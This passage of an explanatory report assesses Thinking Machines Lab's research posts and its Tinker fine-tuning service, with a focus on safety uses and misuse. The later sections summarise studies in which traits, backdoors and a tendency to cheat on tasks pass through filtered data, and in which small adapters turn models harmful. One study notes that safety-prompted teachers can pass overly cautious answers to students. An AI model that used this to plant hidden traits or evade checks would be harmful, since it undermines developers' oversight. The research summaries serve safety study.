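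Another problem is that a single request that needs a reproducible answer can slow down its whole batch. When one request out of eleven needed one, SGLang had to use the slow kernels for all eleven, and throughput fell by 56%. Gond and colleagues avoid this by generating tokens normally, then recomputing them in fixed-size groups only for the requests that need it. If a token differs, the server discards it and everything after it. In the same test, this method reduced throughput by less than 3%.

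Zhao and colleagues instead process each prompt alone, then fill every batch to the same size with dummy tokens so that the fast standard kernels always divide the work the same way. This was 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, though it is wasteful when few requests are running. Both groups accept the post's explanation of the cause but replace its fix with their own.

The deterministic modes also fail in some cases. Qin and colleagues tested whether the raw scores behind each token stayed the same to the last bit when they changed the batch, how the prompt was split, whether the cache was used, or whether the model was reading or generating text. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison, while one version of SGLang's mode matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and generating. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, every version of both modes failed some comparisons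 in all four categories.

These failures are less serious than they sound, because many last-digit differences in a score don't change the chosen token, and Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models. But anyone relying on a deterministic mode has to check that it works for their model and settings. Qin and colleagues built a server program with a formal proof that it is deterministic, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

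Differences between machines are a more basic limit. According to the post, a different GPU or software version may give a different result, and Zhao and colleagues do not guarantee identical results across hardware, kernel versions or number formats. Large models also have to run on several GPUs, and the post does not cover the sums computed across them. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, fills part of this gap with a method that gives identical results however many GPUs share the arithmetic.

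### Is it useful for safety?

The post never mentions safety. It opens by calling reproducibility a bedrock of science and ends with an appeal to engineers not to dismiss small numerical differences as harmless. The only application it develops is reinforcement learning. Other researchers have found safety-related uses for reproducible answers.

Reproducible outputs have an obvious use in repeating evaluations. Gond and colleagues include safety audits among the tasks that need bit-for-bit reproducibility. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models in which the best and worst task scores differed by up to 70% across repeated runs with supposedly deterministic settings. With that much variation, a model could pass a safety test on one run and fail it on the next.

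But a reproducible answer isn't necessarily representative. In the Feynman experiment, 8 of 1,000 answers gave his birthplace differently from the rest. If those 8 had been dangerous, a deterministic server would have given either the safe answer or the dangerous one every time, and a tester who got the safe one would never have learned of the other. Testers looking for rare failures still need many samples with different seeds, but determinism lets them reproduce any failure they find.

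Determinism also helps engineers trace faults. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most probable tokens, so the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. If a server is deterministic, engineers can rerun a bad request exactly and change one thing at a time until the fault disappears. They can also compare today's answers with last week's, and any difference means something in the system has changed.

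The most developed safety use is checking that a provider is running the model it claims. A provider can save money by storing the weights with fewer digits or by substituting a smaller model. This matters for safety because the cheaper version may behave differently from the one the developer tested. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies hosting the open-weight model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on rough measures of how the model used software tools.

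If a provider and a checker use batch-invariant kernels and identical hardware and software, the checker can run the prompt again and see whether the answer is exactly the same. Karvonen and colleagues credit the post with this, but they expect real providers to keep using different chips and software, so checkers will have to allow for harmless differences. In their method, the provider and the checker use the same seed, and the checker measures how far each of the provider's tokens is from the one it would have picked itself. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly without special kernels. The method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. With one model, though, harmless differences between two types of Nvidia GPU made small deviations harder to detect.

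Researchers are also studying this technique as a way to detect hidden messages in a model's output. If the seed and the model largely determine every token, the choice of words can carry little hidden information.

Customers of closed models can't use any method that depends on running the model again because, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, they don't have the weights, the seed or the full input, which may include hidden instructions. Song proposes that the provider attach a mathematical proof to each answer, which requires the provider's cooperation. A survey, *From Models to Services* (2026), found only one method that customers can use alone to verify a served model. The method compares samples of the provider's answers with samples from the reference weights, and in a typical case it detected a distorted model about 77% of the time. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) replaces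 the reference weights with a service the customer already trusts, such as the developer's own, and compares the patterns in very short answers. These statistical methods don't need deterministic servers.

Reproducible answers are therefore useful but not essential for safety work. They are most useful for open-weight models such as Inkling, because anyone with enough hardware can run the comparison.

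On the four tests from the previous section, the post does best on whether outsiders can check the work. The code is public, and other groups have confirmed the main result and corrected the reported slowdown. The company also can't take the release back, because others have already built the kernels into their software. But the post fails the test of being about safety, since the company designed the kernels for reproducibility and RL, not for safeguards or safety evaluations. An uncommitted company would also have lost little by publishing it, and would have drawn interest from engineers it wanted to hire and from RL customers three weeks before Tinker opened.

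The post comes closest to the company's third founding pledge, to speed up outside research on alignment by sharing code and other materials. Karvonen and Reuter did their work at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and used the post's 80 different answers to show why verification is difficult. They mainly took a clear statement of the problem from the company, as their own method is for servers that don't use its kernels.

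## The posts on cheaper training: LoRA and on-policy distillation

The other three posts on Connectionism in 2025 are about training, and two of them describe cheaper ways to fine-tune a model. One appeared two days before Tinker opened and the other on 27 October, according to Thinking Machines Lab's index of the blog. Neither technique was new, but the company worked out when each one does as well as the more expensive alternatives and published the settings.

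### How LoRA works

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues, is about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from 2021. Ordinary fine-tuning, which the post calls full fine-tuning, adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of new numbers as a correction to them.

A model keeps its weights in tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA uses

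W′ = W + γBA

where A and B are the new matrices and γ is a constant that scales the correction. If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The number r is the rank, and the person doing the training chooses it.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, LoRA's matrices A and B hold 32,768 numbers each, or 65,536 together, so LoRA trains one number for every 256 in the original matrix. At rank 1, it trains one for every 2,048.

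The low rank that produces this saving also restricts the corrections LoRA can make, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight independently. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. If the column is (1, 2) and the row is (3, 4, 5), their product has the rows (3, 4, 5) and (6, 8, 10). The second row is twice the first, and in any rank-1 correction every row is a multiple of the row in A. A rank-8 correction is the sum of eight such matrices.

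*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) had compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Full fine-tuning produced weight changes with a rank 10 to 100 times greater than people typically use for LoRA, and Biderman's team thought this might explain some of LoRA's weaker results. Schulman's team accepted that LoRA does worse on very large datasets but suspected that it had enough capacity for the smaller ones people usually fine-tune on.

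LoRA, which Tinker uses, also has practical advantages for a company that hosts other people's models. The pair of small matrices, called an adapter, is quick to load and move. One server can keep a single copy of the original model in memory and answer requests from many customers at once, each with their own adapter. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

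### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 on two public datasets, Tulu 3 for following instructions and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. For each rank, they tried a range of learning rates (the size of each training step) and kept the best result, so that a poorly chosen rate couldn't make one method look worse. They compared the methods by loss rather than by scoring finished answers.

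High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at nearly the same pace. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, at a point that depended on the rank. The explanation in the post is that an adapter runs out of capacity. Earlier researchers had found that a network can store about two bits per weight, and memorising a typical training text takes about one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights, so on these figures it could memorise roughly 6 million tokens. The estimate is pessimistic, since a model that learns a general pattern doesn't have to memorise every example. An adapter that is too small for its data can still improve, but more slowly.

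LoRA also fell behind in two cases that had nothing to do with running out of capacity:

- Large batches. The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update. On a 10,000-example subset of OpenThoughts3, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning widened as the batches grew, and a higher rank didn't close it. Both methods did best with small batches, so this may not matter much in practice.
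- Adapters on the attention layers only. The inventors of LoRA had recommended adapting just these layers, but most of the weights are in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. An attention-only adapter with 250 million numbers did clearly worse than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million.

The most useful finding for practitioners is probably that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 models put the ratio at 9.8. The team couldn't explain this, and their attempt at a theory predicted that the ratio would grow with the model's width, reaching 64 at a width of 4,096. Anyone who used the full fine-tuning rate for LoRA would have got a worse result and might have blamed LoRA.

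### The cost of a training step, and reinforcement learning at rank 1

The computing saved per training step follows from counting multiplications. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning needs N² multiplications to run the model forwards, N² to pass the error back through the layer, and N² to work out how each weight should change. LoRA replaces the last of these with about 6Nr, so the totals are

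full fine-tuning: 3N²
LoRA: 2N² + 6Nr

With N = 4,096 and r = 8, full fine-tuning takes 50.3 million operations and LoRA takes 33.8 million, or 67% as many. LoRA's advantage shrinks as the rank r rises and disappears when r reaches N/6, about 683 in this example. The count excludes the work of computing attention, which can be large for long texts.

The result that drew the most attention was that in reinforcement learning (RL) on two sets of mathematics problems, LoRA reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. In a larger test on harder problems, LoRA at different ranks and full fine-tuning produced almost identical improvement, and models trained either way learned to backtrack and check their own work.

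The post explains this by how little information RL provides. Each attempt gets one score, which carries about one bit if it only records whether the answer was right. The team trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the model had at most 320,000 bits to learn from, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. In supervised learning, a thousand-token answer carries roughly a thousand times as much information as one RL score.

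They also predicted, but didn't test, that low-rank LoRA could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, because the 5.3 million attempts in that training supply only 5.3 million bits. All their RL experiments used mathematics with checkable answers, so the case for rank 1 is weaker for tasks with richer feedback.

### What others found when they repeated it

Others quickly reproduced the work. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* is a guide to reproducing the results in TRL, the company's free training software. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* used a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and confirmed that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small amounts of data, in both supervised learning and RL. It also found the tenfold difference in learning rate.

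The Weekly Kaitchup's *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems* reported that the rank-1 claim seemed to hold only partially when Hugging Face tried it on its own small model, SmolLM3. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, a practitioner who writes as kalomaze described adding LoRA to the RL program prime-rl and agreed with the post's main lesson, that LoRA's limit is how much information the training signal carries.

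Four weeks later, the company itself reported another shortfall. Kevin Lu and colleagues trained a model on 400,000 long worked solutions, and a rank-32 adapter finished 13% behind full fine-tuning on a mathematics test. This fits the capacity explanation, since that is a lot for a small adapter to hold, but it also means "without regret" applies only to a particular range of data sizes and ranks.

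### Why copying a teacher's answers goes wrong

In distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger. The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. Engineers call this off-policy training because the text doesn't come from the student. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, by Lu and colleagues, is about a weakness of this method, which is that the student only trains on text the teacher wrote.

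Suppose the student has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher never would. Its chance of writing 200 tokens without such a slip is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. After the first slip, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, so further mistakes become more likely. The teacher's solutions show how to continue a sound argument but not how to recover from the student's errors.

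RL avoids this problem because the student trains on its own attempts, but it gives only one score per attempt, which doesn't show which step went wrong. The post compares RL to learning chess by playing alone and finding out only who won, and off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner never reaches. On-policy distillation is like playing your own games while a teacher grades every move.

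### The loss, token by token

The student writes an answer, and the teacher then reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each token. The penalty for a token is

log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

The average of this over the text the student writes is the reverse KL divergence, the measure Horace He's team used in their RL experiment.

Suppose the next token in an answer can only be A or B. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives A 0.9 and B 0.1.

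- If the student writes A, the penalty is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59, which is a reward.
- If it writes B, the penalty is log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61.

The student writes each half the time, so the average penalty is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.51. Training makes A more probable and B less so. Once the student also gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, both penalties are zero and the student has nothing more to learn at that point.

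The teacher model scores each token given the text before it. In one example from the post, a small Qwen model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher heavily penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty because it followed from the earlier text.

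On-policy distillation takes little compute because the small model generates the text, which is the slow part, and the large teacher model processes the finished text in a single pass. Engineers whose RL software already penalises a model for drifting away from a reference model can switch to on-policy distillation by using the teacher as the reference, which changes about one line of code.

The loss is averaged only over text the student writes, so the student can't learn from it to produce text it never writes. The mathematics experiment therefore began with ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions.

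Lu and colleagues credit several earlier groups. In DAGGER, an algorithm from 2010, a teacher judged the situations that a student's own actions led to. Agarwal and colleagues and Gu and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen team used it for Qwen3. Lu and colleagues describe their mathematics result as a replication of the Qwen team's.

### The mathematics experiment

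The Qwen team had reported the following scores on AIME'24, a set of math competition problems. Training began with the same first stage, followed by either RL or on-policy distillation.

| Training | AIME'24 score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines started with the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model, which had not been trained as an assistant. Fine-tuning it on 400,000 solutions from another model raised its score to 60%, and on-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. The team estimated that reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more solutions would take about 2 million solutions and 9 times as much computing as distillation, or 30 times as much if the teacher still had to write the solutions.

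The team estimated the expensive side of that comparison rather than measuring it. They extrapolated the 2 million figure from a trend line and estimated the cost of RL from Qwen's GPU hours, under assumptions about how Qwen trained. The Qwen figures in the table support a roughly tenfold saving, so the general claim is believable even if the exact multiple isn't.

A second experiment compared the two methods directly. The team trained a model with RL, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, where RL had taken 70, and the team put the saving in computing at 50 to 100 times. Lu and colleagues explain that RL uses most of its computing to search for a good strategy, while distillation only has to pass the strategy on. The saving applies only once a teacher exists, and in this experiment the team needed the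 RL run to produce one.

Thinking Machines also tried training the student on a single problem, a limit involving cube roots, which it attempted 5,120 times. The student then came close to the teacher's score on the whole AIME test. By contrast, RL on one repeated problem often just teaches a model to memorise the answer.

### Restoring lost behaviour

The other main experiment is closer to what a Tinker customer might want. The company wanted an assistant with knowledge of its internal documents, so it fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them and measured the model's knowledge and how well it followed instructions. Some versions mixed ordinary chat text into the training to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

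| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone nearly halved the instruction-following score. Mixing in chat data helped, but no mixture fully prevented the drop. Using LoRA for the document training didn't prevent it either, and the model learned less. The team then used the original model as the teacher on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. Instruction following almost recovered, and the model kept its new knowledge and even gained a little more.

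The team also found that a larger Qwen model got worse at following instructions when fine-tuned on its own answers, even though this should change nothing. They suggest that every finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so each update shifts the model a little, and the next batch no longer quite matches what the model would produce. On-policy distillation avoids this drift because the student keeps producing fresh text and the teacher stays fixed.

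### Later work on on-policy distillation

By 2026 on-policy distillation had become a standard part of training, and researchers were studying its failures. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, gives two conditions for success: the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities the student lacks. A higher score alone doesn't make a good teacher. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, an Apple paper by Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, treats it as an open question when the teacher's token-by-token grades help and when they do harm.

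Models trained by RL often find ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted. In the post, Lu and colleagues call reverse KL "unhackable" because a student can only get a low penalty by doing things its teacher would probably do. That's true, but the teacher can be wrong. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) proposes comparing the teacher's grades for an attempt with whether the attempt succeeded, and throwing out the attempts where the two disagree. This check needs no extra attempts or teacher calls, but it does need a task with a known right answer.

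The company has kept its recipe usable. It retired the original Qwen3 models from Tinker, and in June 2026 it updated the post to say that the published code had switched to newer models.

### Modular manifolds

Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds*, a September 2025 post by Jeremy Bernstein, is the most mathematical of the three and the least tied to Tinker. Weights can grow or shrink during training, which makes it hard to choose a good step size. Bernstein's solution is to restrict each weight matrix to those that leave an input's length unchanged (a set called the Stiefel manifold) and to choose updates that stay close to that set. He then sketches a way to divide the learning rate among layers according to how strongly each one affects the output. In the only experiment, a small image classifier trained in under a minute, the method was more accurate than AdamW, a common training algorithm,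 but took longer per step. Bernstein credits two outside researchers, Jianlin Su and Franz Louis Cesista, for work that led to the solution, and lists open problems for others. He also mentions that such constraints make it easier to guarantee that a small disturbance won't change a model's output much, which could help with safety one day, though the post doesn't pursue this.

### What cheap training does for safety research

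None of the three posts has a passage on safety. Schulman's team wanted to make fine-tuning "widely accessible", and Lu's post ends with the topic of adapting models to their users. These two posts were good advertising for Tinker.

Safety researchers can still use the work. LoRA lets a university group train many versions of a model and compare them. In the Carnegie Mellon University study *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, in a dozen combinations of subject and task, to see how bad behaviour spreads. Such groups were using LoRA before Schulman's post, which mostly gave them advice about settings and some assurance that LoRA results carry over to full fine-tuning.

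On-policy distillation has a more direct use for safety, because fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. If distilling from the original model brings back its instruction following, it might bring back its refusals too. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, but Askin and colleagues tried something similar. They trained models to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and then retrained them with a well-behaved teacher on ordinary questions. This brought the models close to their original behaviour, whether they copied the teacher's answers or learned through on-policy distillation.

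The choice of method mattered more in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), where the teacher had learned safe behaviour from the first stage of its training and the student was a standard model of the same size. On-policy distillation made the student much harder to trick into giving harmful answers and largely kept its other abilities. Training the student to copy the teacher's text could leave it easier to trick than ordinary safety training would have.

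A developer doesn't even need a second model. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the teacher is a model with a written safety policy in its prompt, and the student learns to answer as if the policy were in its own prompt. This is a cheap way to turn a written policy into actual behaviour. But a teacher with safety principles in its prompt tends to give short, cautious and repetitive answers, and the student can pick up that style along with the principles. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes this problem and addresses it by recalibrating the teacher before the student learns from it.

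### The same tools in other hands

Cheaper training makes it easier to repair a model, but also to spoil one. Askin and colleagues trained their badly behaved teacher models on datasets of about 4,100 examples from a single area. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, this raised the share of coherent but harmful or misleading answers from 6.7% to about 83%. The resulting adapter is a small file, much easier to share than a whole model.

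They then used those teachers to train well-behaved students on ordinary questions. The share of harmful answers rose to 57.6% in students that copied the teacher's answers and to 67.2% in students trained with on-policy distillation. They had removed any answers that looked harmful before the first group copied them.

The on-policy result is harder to explain, since the student wrote all the text and the teacher only graded it. One possible explanation is that the student might write something harmful by chance and the teacher might reward it. Askin and colleagues tested this on another model by deleting the student's harmful answers before every update, which removed 15–20% of the text. The student still became just as badly behaved. The teacher seems to shift the student's probabilities everywhere, including in answers that look fine.

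The questions used for training affected how much bad behaviour passed from teacher to student. When mathematics problems replaced ordinary questions, the rate of harmful answers was only about 25% for both methods, even with six times as many problems, but this was still almost four times the original rate. In another test, the student learned only to match the teacher's probabilities while reading correct reference solutions to the problems, and harmful answers still rose to 21.8%.

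In the experiments, good teachers restored good behaviour almost completely, while bad teachers passed on only part of their bad behaviour. The suggested reason is that the models had been through extensive safety training before anyone tampered with them. This difference helps defenders only a little, because someone who wants a badly behaved model can train it directly on harmful examples instead of using distillation.

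### Traits that pass through unrelated data

These results belong to a line of research that began with *Subliminal Learning*, a paper that Alex Cloud and colleagues released in July 2025, three months before Lu's post. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model in its prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
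2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says cats much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the same with harmful behaviour, passed on through numbers, computer code and written reasoning. So a developer who trains on another model's output can't make that output safe just by reading it and removing what looks bad.

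Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's internal numbers in a consistent direction, which slightly changes everything it writes, including lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists can predict them better by shifting its own internal numbers the same way. That direction also corresponds to loving cats in a copy of the same model, but it usually corresponds to something else in a different model, which is why traits rarely pass between unrelated models. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher but kept the prompt, students trained on its output showed almost none of the trait.

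The evidence conflicts on whether this happens outside the laboratory, which partly determines how worried people should be. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments, it was strongest at middling ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained with a ChatGPT-style prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same prompt, but in 0.9% when given Qwen's default prompt. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with low-rank training.

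*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) takes the opposite view, that subliminal learning is general, and demonstrates it on seven new tasks. It relies on a mathematical argument that when the teacher and student started as the same model, one small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student towards the teacher. This is compatible with the LoRA results, because the argument gives the direction of the movement but doesn't establish whether it will be large enough to notice after thousands of steps. Cloud's team also found its strongest effects in OpenAI's models, which it trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's methods, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA was responsible.

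Later tests found that a wider range of traits can pass from a teacher model to its student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers passed on a liking for an animal through paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text contradicted that preference. For dolphins, the effect was 18.1 percentage points with contradictory text and 19.1 with unrelated text. The experiments in *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a trigger), better letter counting and a tendency to cheat on computer tasks, though the results were sensitive to the exact set-up.

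On-policy distillation doesn't prevent this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the teacher and student came from the same base model, as they did in Lu's main experiments. After training on 5,024 of its own answers, every student favoured its teacher's animal more than a comparison student did. Lu's single-problem mathematics run used about the same number, 5,120. So a training run that almost anyone could afford can be long enough to pass on a trait that nobody was looking for.

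Anyone using on-policy distillation therefore has reason to test the teacher for bad behaviour and find out where it came from, as well as to check the training text. The posts don't include this advice. The risk was low in Thinking Machines' own experiments because the teachers were well-known public models or versions the company had trained itself, but readers who follow the recipe can use any teacher.

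Testing safety in the second post would have taken little extra work. The team already had the original assistant, the version damaged by document training and the version repaired by distillation. Running a standard set of harmful requests through all three would have shown whether refusals weaken and recover as instruction following did. If so, the company would have had a tested recipe for safer fine-tuning, which it promised to share in its second founding pledge.

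## Tinker: how the fine-tuning service works and how misuse is policed

Thinking Machines Lab sells fine-tuning through Tinker, which opened on 1 October 2025. Tinker was the company's first product, and so the first to which it had to apply its pledge to prevent misuse while maximizing users' freedom.

### What the customer does and what the company does

Fine-tuning a large model usually takes many GPUs, software to divide the model among them, and engineers to restart the job when a machine fails. Tinker's customers leave all of that to the company. They write a short Python program that runs on an ordinary computer and sends commands to the company's servers, which hold the model. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation, the main commands are:

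- `forward_backward`, which runs the model on a batch of examples and works out how each trainable weight should change to lower the loss, without changing anything yet;
- `optim_step`, which makes the changes;
- `sample`, which generates text with the model in its current state;
- `save_state`, which stores the trained weights so that the customer can continue later.

Customers also choose the batch size, the learning rate, the data in each batch and when to test the model, according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*. Tinker therefore gives them more control than a service that takes a dataset and returns a finished model.

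Tinker has separate commands for calculating a change to a model and applying it, so customers can combine several batches into one update or write their own loss function. Thinking Machines Lab claimed in its launch post that the commands can be used for most common fine-tuning methods. It also released the Tinker Cookbook, a free library of programs for many of those methods.

### A small training job

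Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customers' emails into its own categories. Its staff have already sorted 2,000 emails, each about 500 tokens long including the label, and another 200 for testing. With Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the job might go like this:

1. The shop's program gives Tinker the name of the base model, and Tinker sets up a new adapter, the small set of extra weights that LoRA trains.
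2. The program turns 100 emails and their labels into tokens and sends them with `forward_backward`.
3. It sends `optim_step` with a learning rate, and Tinker adjusts the adapter.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the other emails. One pass through all of them takes 20 updates, so three passes take 60.
5. It uses `sample` to sort the 200 test emails without their labels and compares the answers with the staff's.
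6. If the results are good, the shop saves the adapter and downloads it. If not, it changes the data or the learning rate and tries again.

The three passes cover 3 million tokens and cost $1.32. The rank-8 adapter has about 24 million numbers and takes up about 50 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. The shop can run the two together on its own computers or leave the adapter on Tinker and send new emails there.

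Larger customers do much the same. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* product page, the investment firm Bridgewater trained a large Qwen model to pick out relevant financial news and analysis. The model was right 84.66% of the time on new documents, compared with 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cost one-fourteenth as much to run. Thinking Machines Lab chose this result to advertise the service, but it shows why a business might pay to train a model instead of paying to use a more capable general-purpose one.

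In reinforcement learning (RL), the customer's program uses `sample` to get the model's attempts at a task. It scores the attempts, sends them back for training and refreshes the copy of the model that writes the next ones. With 100 problems, 16 attempts at each and 500 tokens per attempt, a round on Inkling 2 Small costs $0.80 for writing the attempts and $1.20 for training on them. A hundred rounds would cost about $200, plus a small charge for reading the prompts.

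The scoring program runs on the customer's computer, so the company receives the model's attempts and numbers based on their scores, but not the scoring rule. This makes misuse harder to spot, because the rule is often the clearest evidence of what the customer is training the model to do.

### Shared machines, models and prices

Tinker offers only LoRA, so customers can share one copy of each base model. Separate copies of Inkling for 100 customers would take up nearly 200 terabytes. Thinking Machines Lab said it uses LoRA because many training jobs can share the same pool of GPUs, which lowers costs.

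In mid-November 2026, the service listed about two dozen models with between 4 billion and 2.8 trillion weights. Three were the company's own, and the rest came from Nvidia, OpenAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The table shows selected prices from Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Reading a prompt | Writing an answer | Training |
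|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 8 billion | $0.195 | $0.60 | $0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 117 billion | $0.33 | $0.84 | $0.737 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 594 billion | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | $0.60 | $3.60 | $4.98 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975 billion | $1.87 | $4.68 | $5.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | $3.78 | $12.15 | $14.58 |
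| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 |

The company bases its prices for models like Inkling on how many weights they use per token, not on their total size. This partly explains why training Inkling 2 Small costs less than half as much as training Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which is 22 times smaller but uses all its weights for each one. Training on long texts costs more, and the price for Inkling 2 Small doubles when the limit rises from 64,000 to 256,000 tokens. According to LLM Reference's *Tinker*, Inkling 2 Mini joined the service around 20 November at $0.15 for reading and $0.50 for writing.

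### Who can use it

Tinker launched as a private beta with a waiting list. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* reported that the company would approve users over time and added its own suggestion that this vetting could help stop people from building harmful models. The company's launch post did not mention misuse or explain how the company would choose among applicants, and a new service with limited GPUs might have needed a waiting list anyway. The early users named in the post were research groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, all low-risk customers whose names were good publicity.

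Thinking Machines Lab announced on 12 December 2025 that Tinker was open to everybody, ending a waiting list that had lasted about ten weeks. On the same day, it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model and the largest on the service so far, and a standard interface that lets other software use a customer's model, even during training. So the company stopped approving customers just as the service became more powerful, and it did not announce a new check to replace approval.

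Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) now require customers to give accurate account information, authorise a payment method and confirm that they aren't subject to trade sanctions, which is ordinary for an online business service. Keeping the approval step would have been better evidence of commitment to safety, since it would have slowed sales. But it would also have kept out many harmless users, and the company pledged at its founding to give users as much freedom as possible.

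### What customers may not do

All Tinker users accept the company's service terms, last updated on 10 January 2026. The acceptable use policy in these terms is mostly standard. Customers may not break the law, commit fraud, impersonate people, send spam or viruses, or promote hatred, violence or harm. They also may not use the service in any way the company, in its sole discretion, considers harmful or objectionable. This clause lets the company act against almost any customer and makes it hard for customers to know which uses are prohibited.

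The list does not name biological or chemical weapons, attacks on power grids, or sexual images of children. Thinking Machines Lab explicitly banned all of these in its model policy of July 2026, when it released Inkling. That policy covers model weights "made available by" the company and modified versions of them, which most naturally means its own models. If so, a customer who fine-tunes Kimi or Qwen on Tinker has to follow only the general list and any terms set by that model's developer.

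The company could still suspend someone for training a weapons assistant on Kimi, but the rules don't make this clear. One added sentence could fix this by extending the detailed policy to every model on Tinker.

Neither set of rules clearly forbids training a model to stop refusing requests. The service terms prohibit customers from bypassing restrictions on access to Tinker, but that rule doesn't address how they train models. The July policy prohibits removing a model's safeguards, but its wording seems to apply only when the removal serves another prohibited purpose.

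This leaves room for legitimate work. Safety researchers need to study how refusals break down, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers them up to $50,000 in Tinker credits. But the company therefore can't easily treat a model without refusals as a violation in itself. It has to find out what the customer wants the model for, which is much harder.

Outsiders can't tell from the written rules how the company applies them. For example, customers may not upload legally protected data, including health information, but one of the success stories on the product page is about Lightning Rod Labs, which used patients' clinical notes to train a model to predict events such as dialysis. The notes may have been anonymous, or Lightning Rod Labs may have had a separate contract that overrode the standard terms.

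### What the company can see and stop

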